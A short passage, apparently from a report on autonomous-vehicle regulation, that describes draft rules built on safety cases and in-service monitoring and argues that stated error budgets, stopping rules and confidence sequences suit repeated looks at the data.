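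The new rules centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

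With that approach, controlling interim looks probably depends on the safety case. An assessor can judge whether the looks exceeded the error budget only if the manufacturer has stated a required bound, an error budget and a stopping rule. Monitoring after approval also involves repeated looks at growing data, so a confidence sequence would suit it better than a new fixed-length test for each report.
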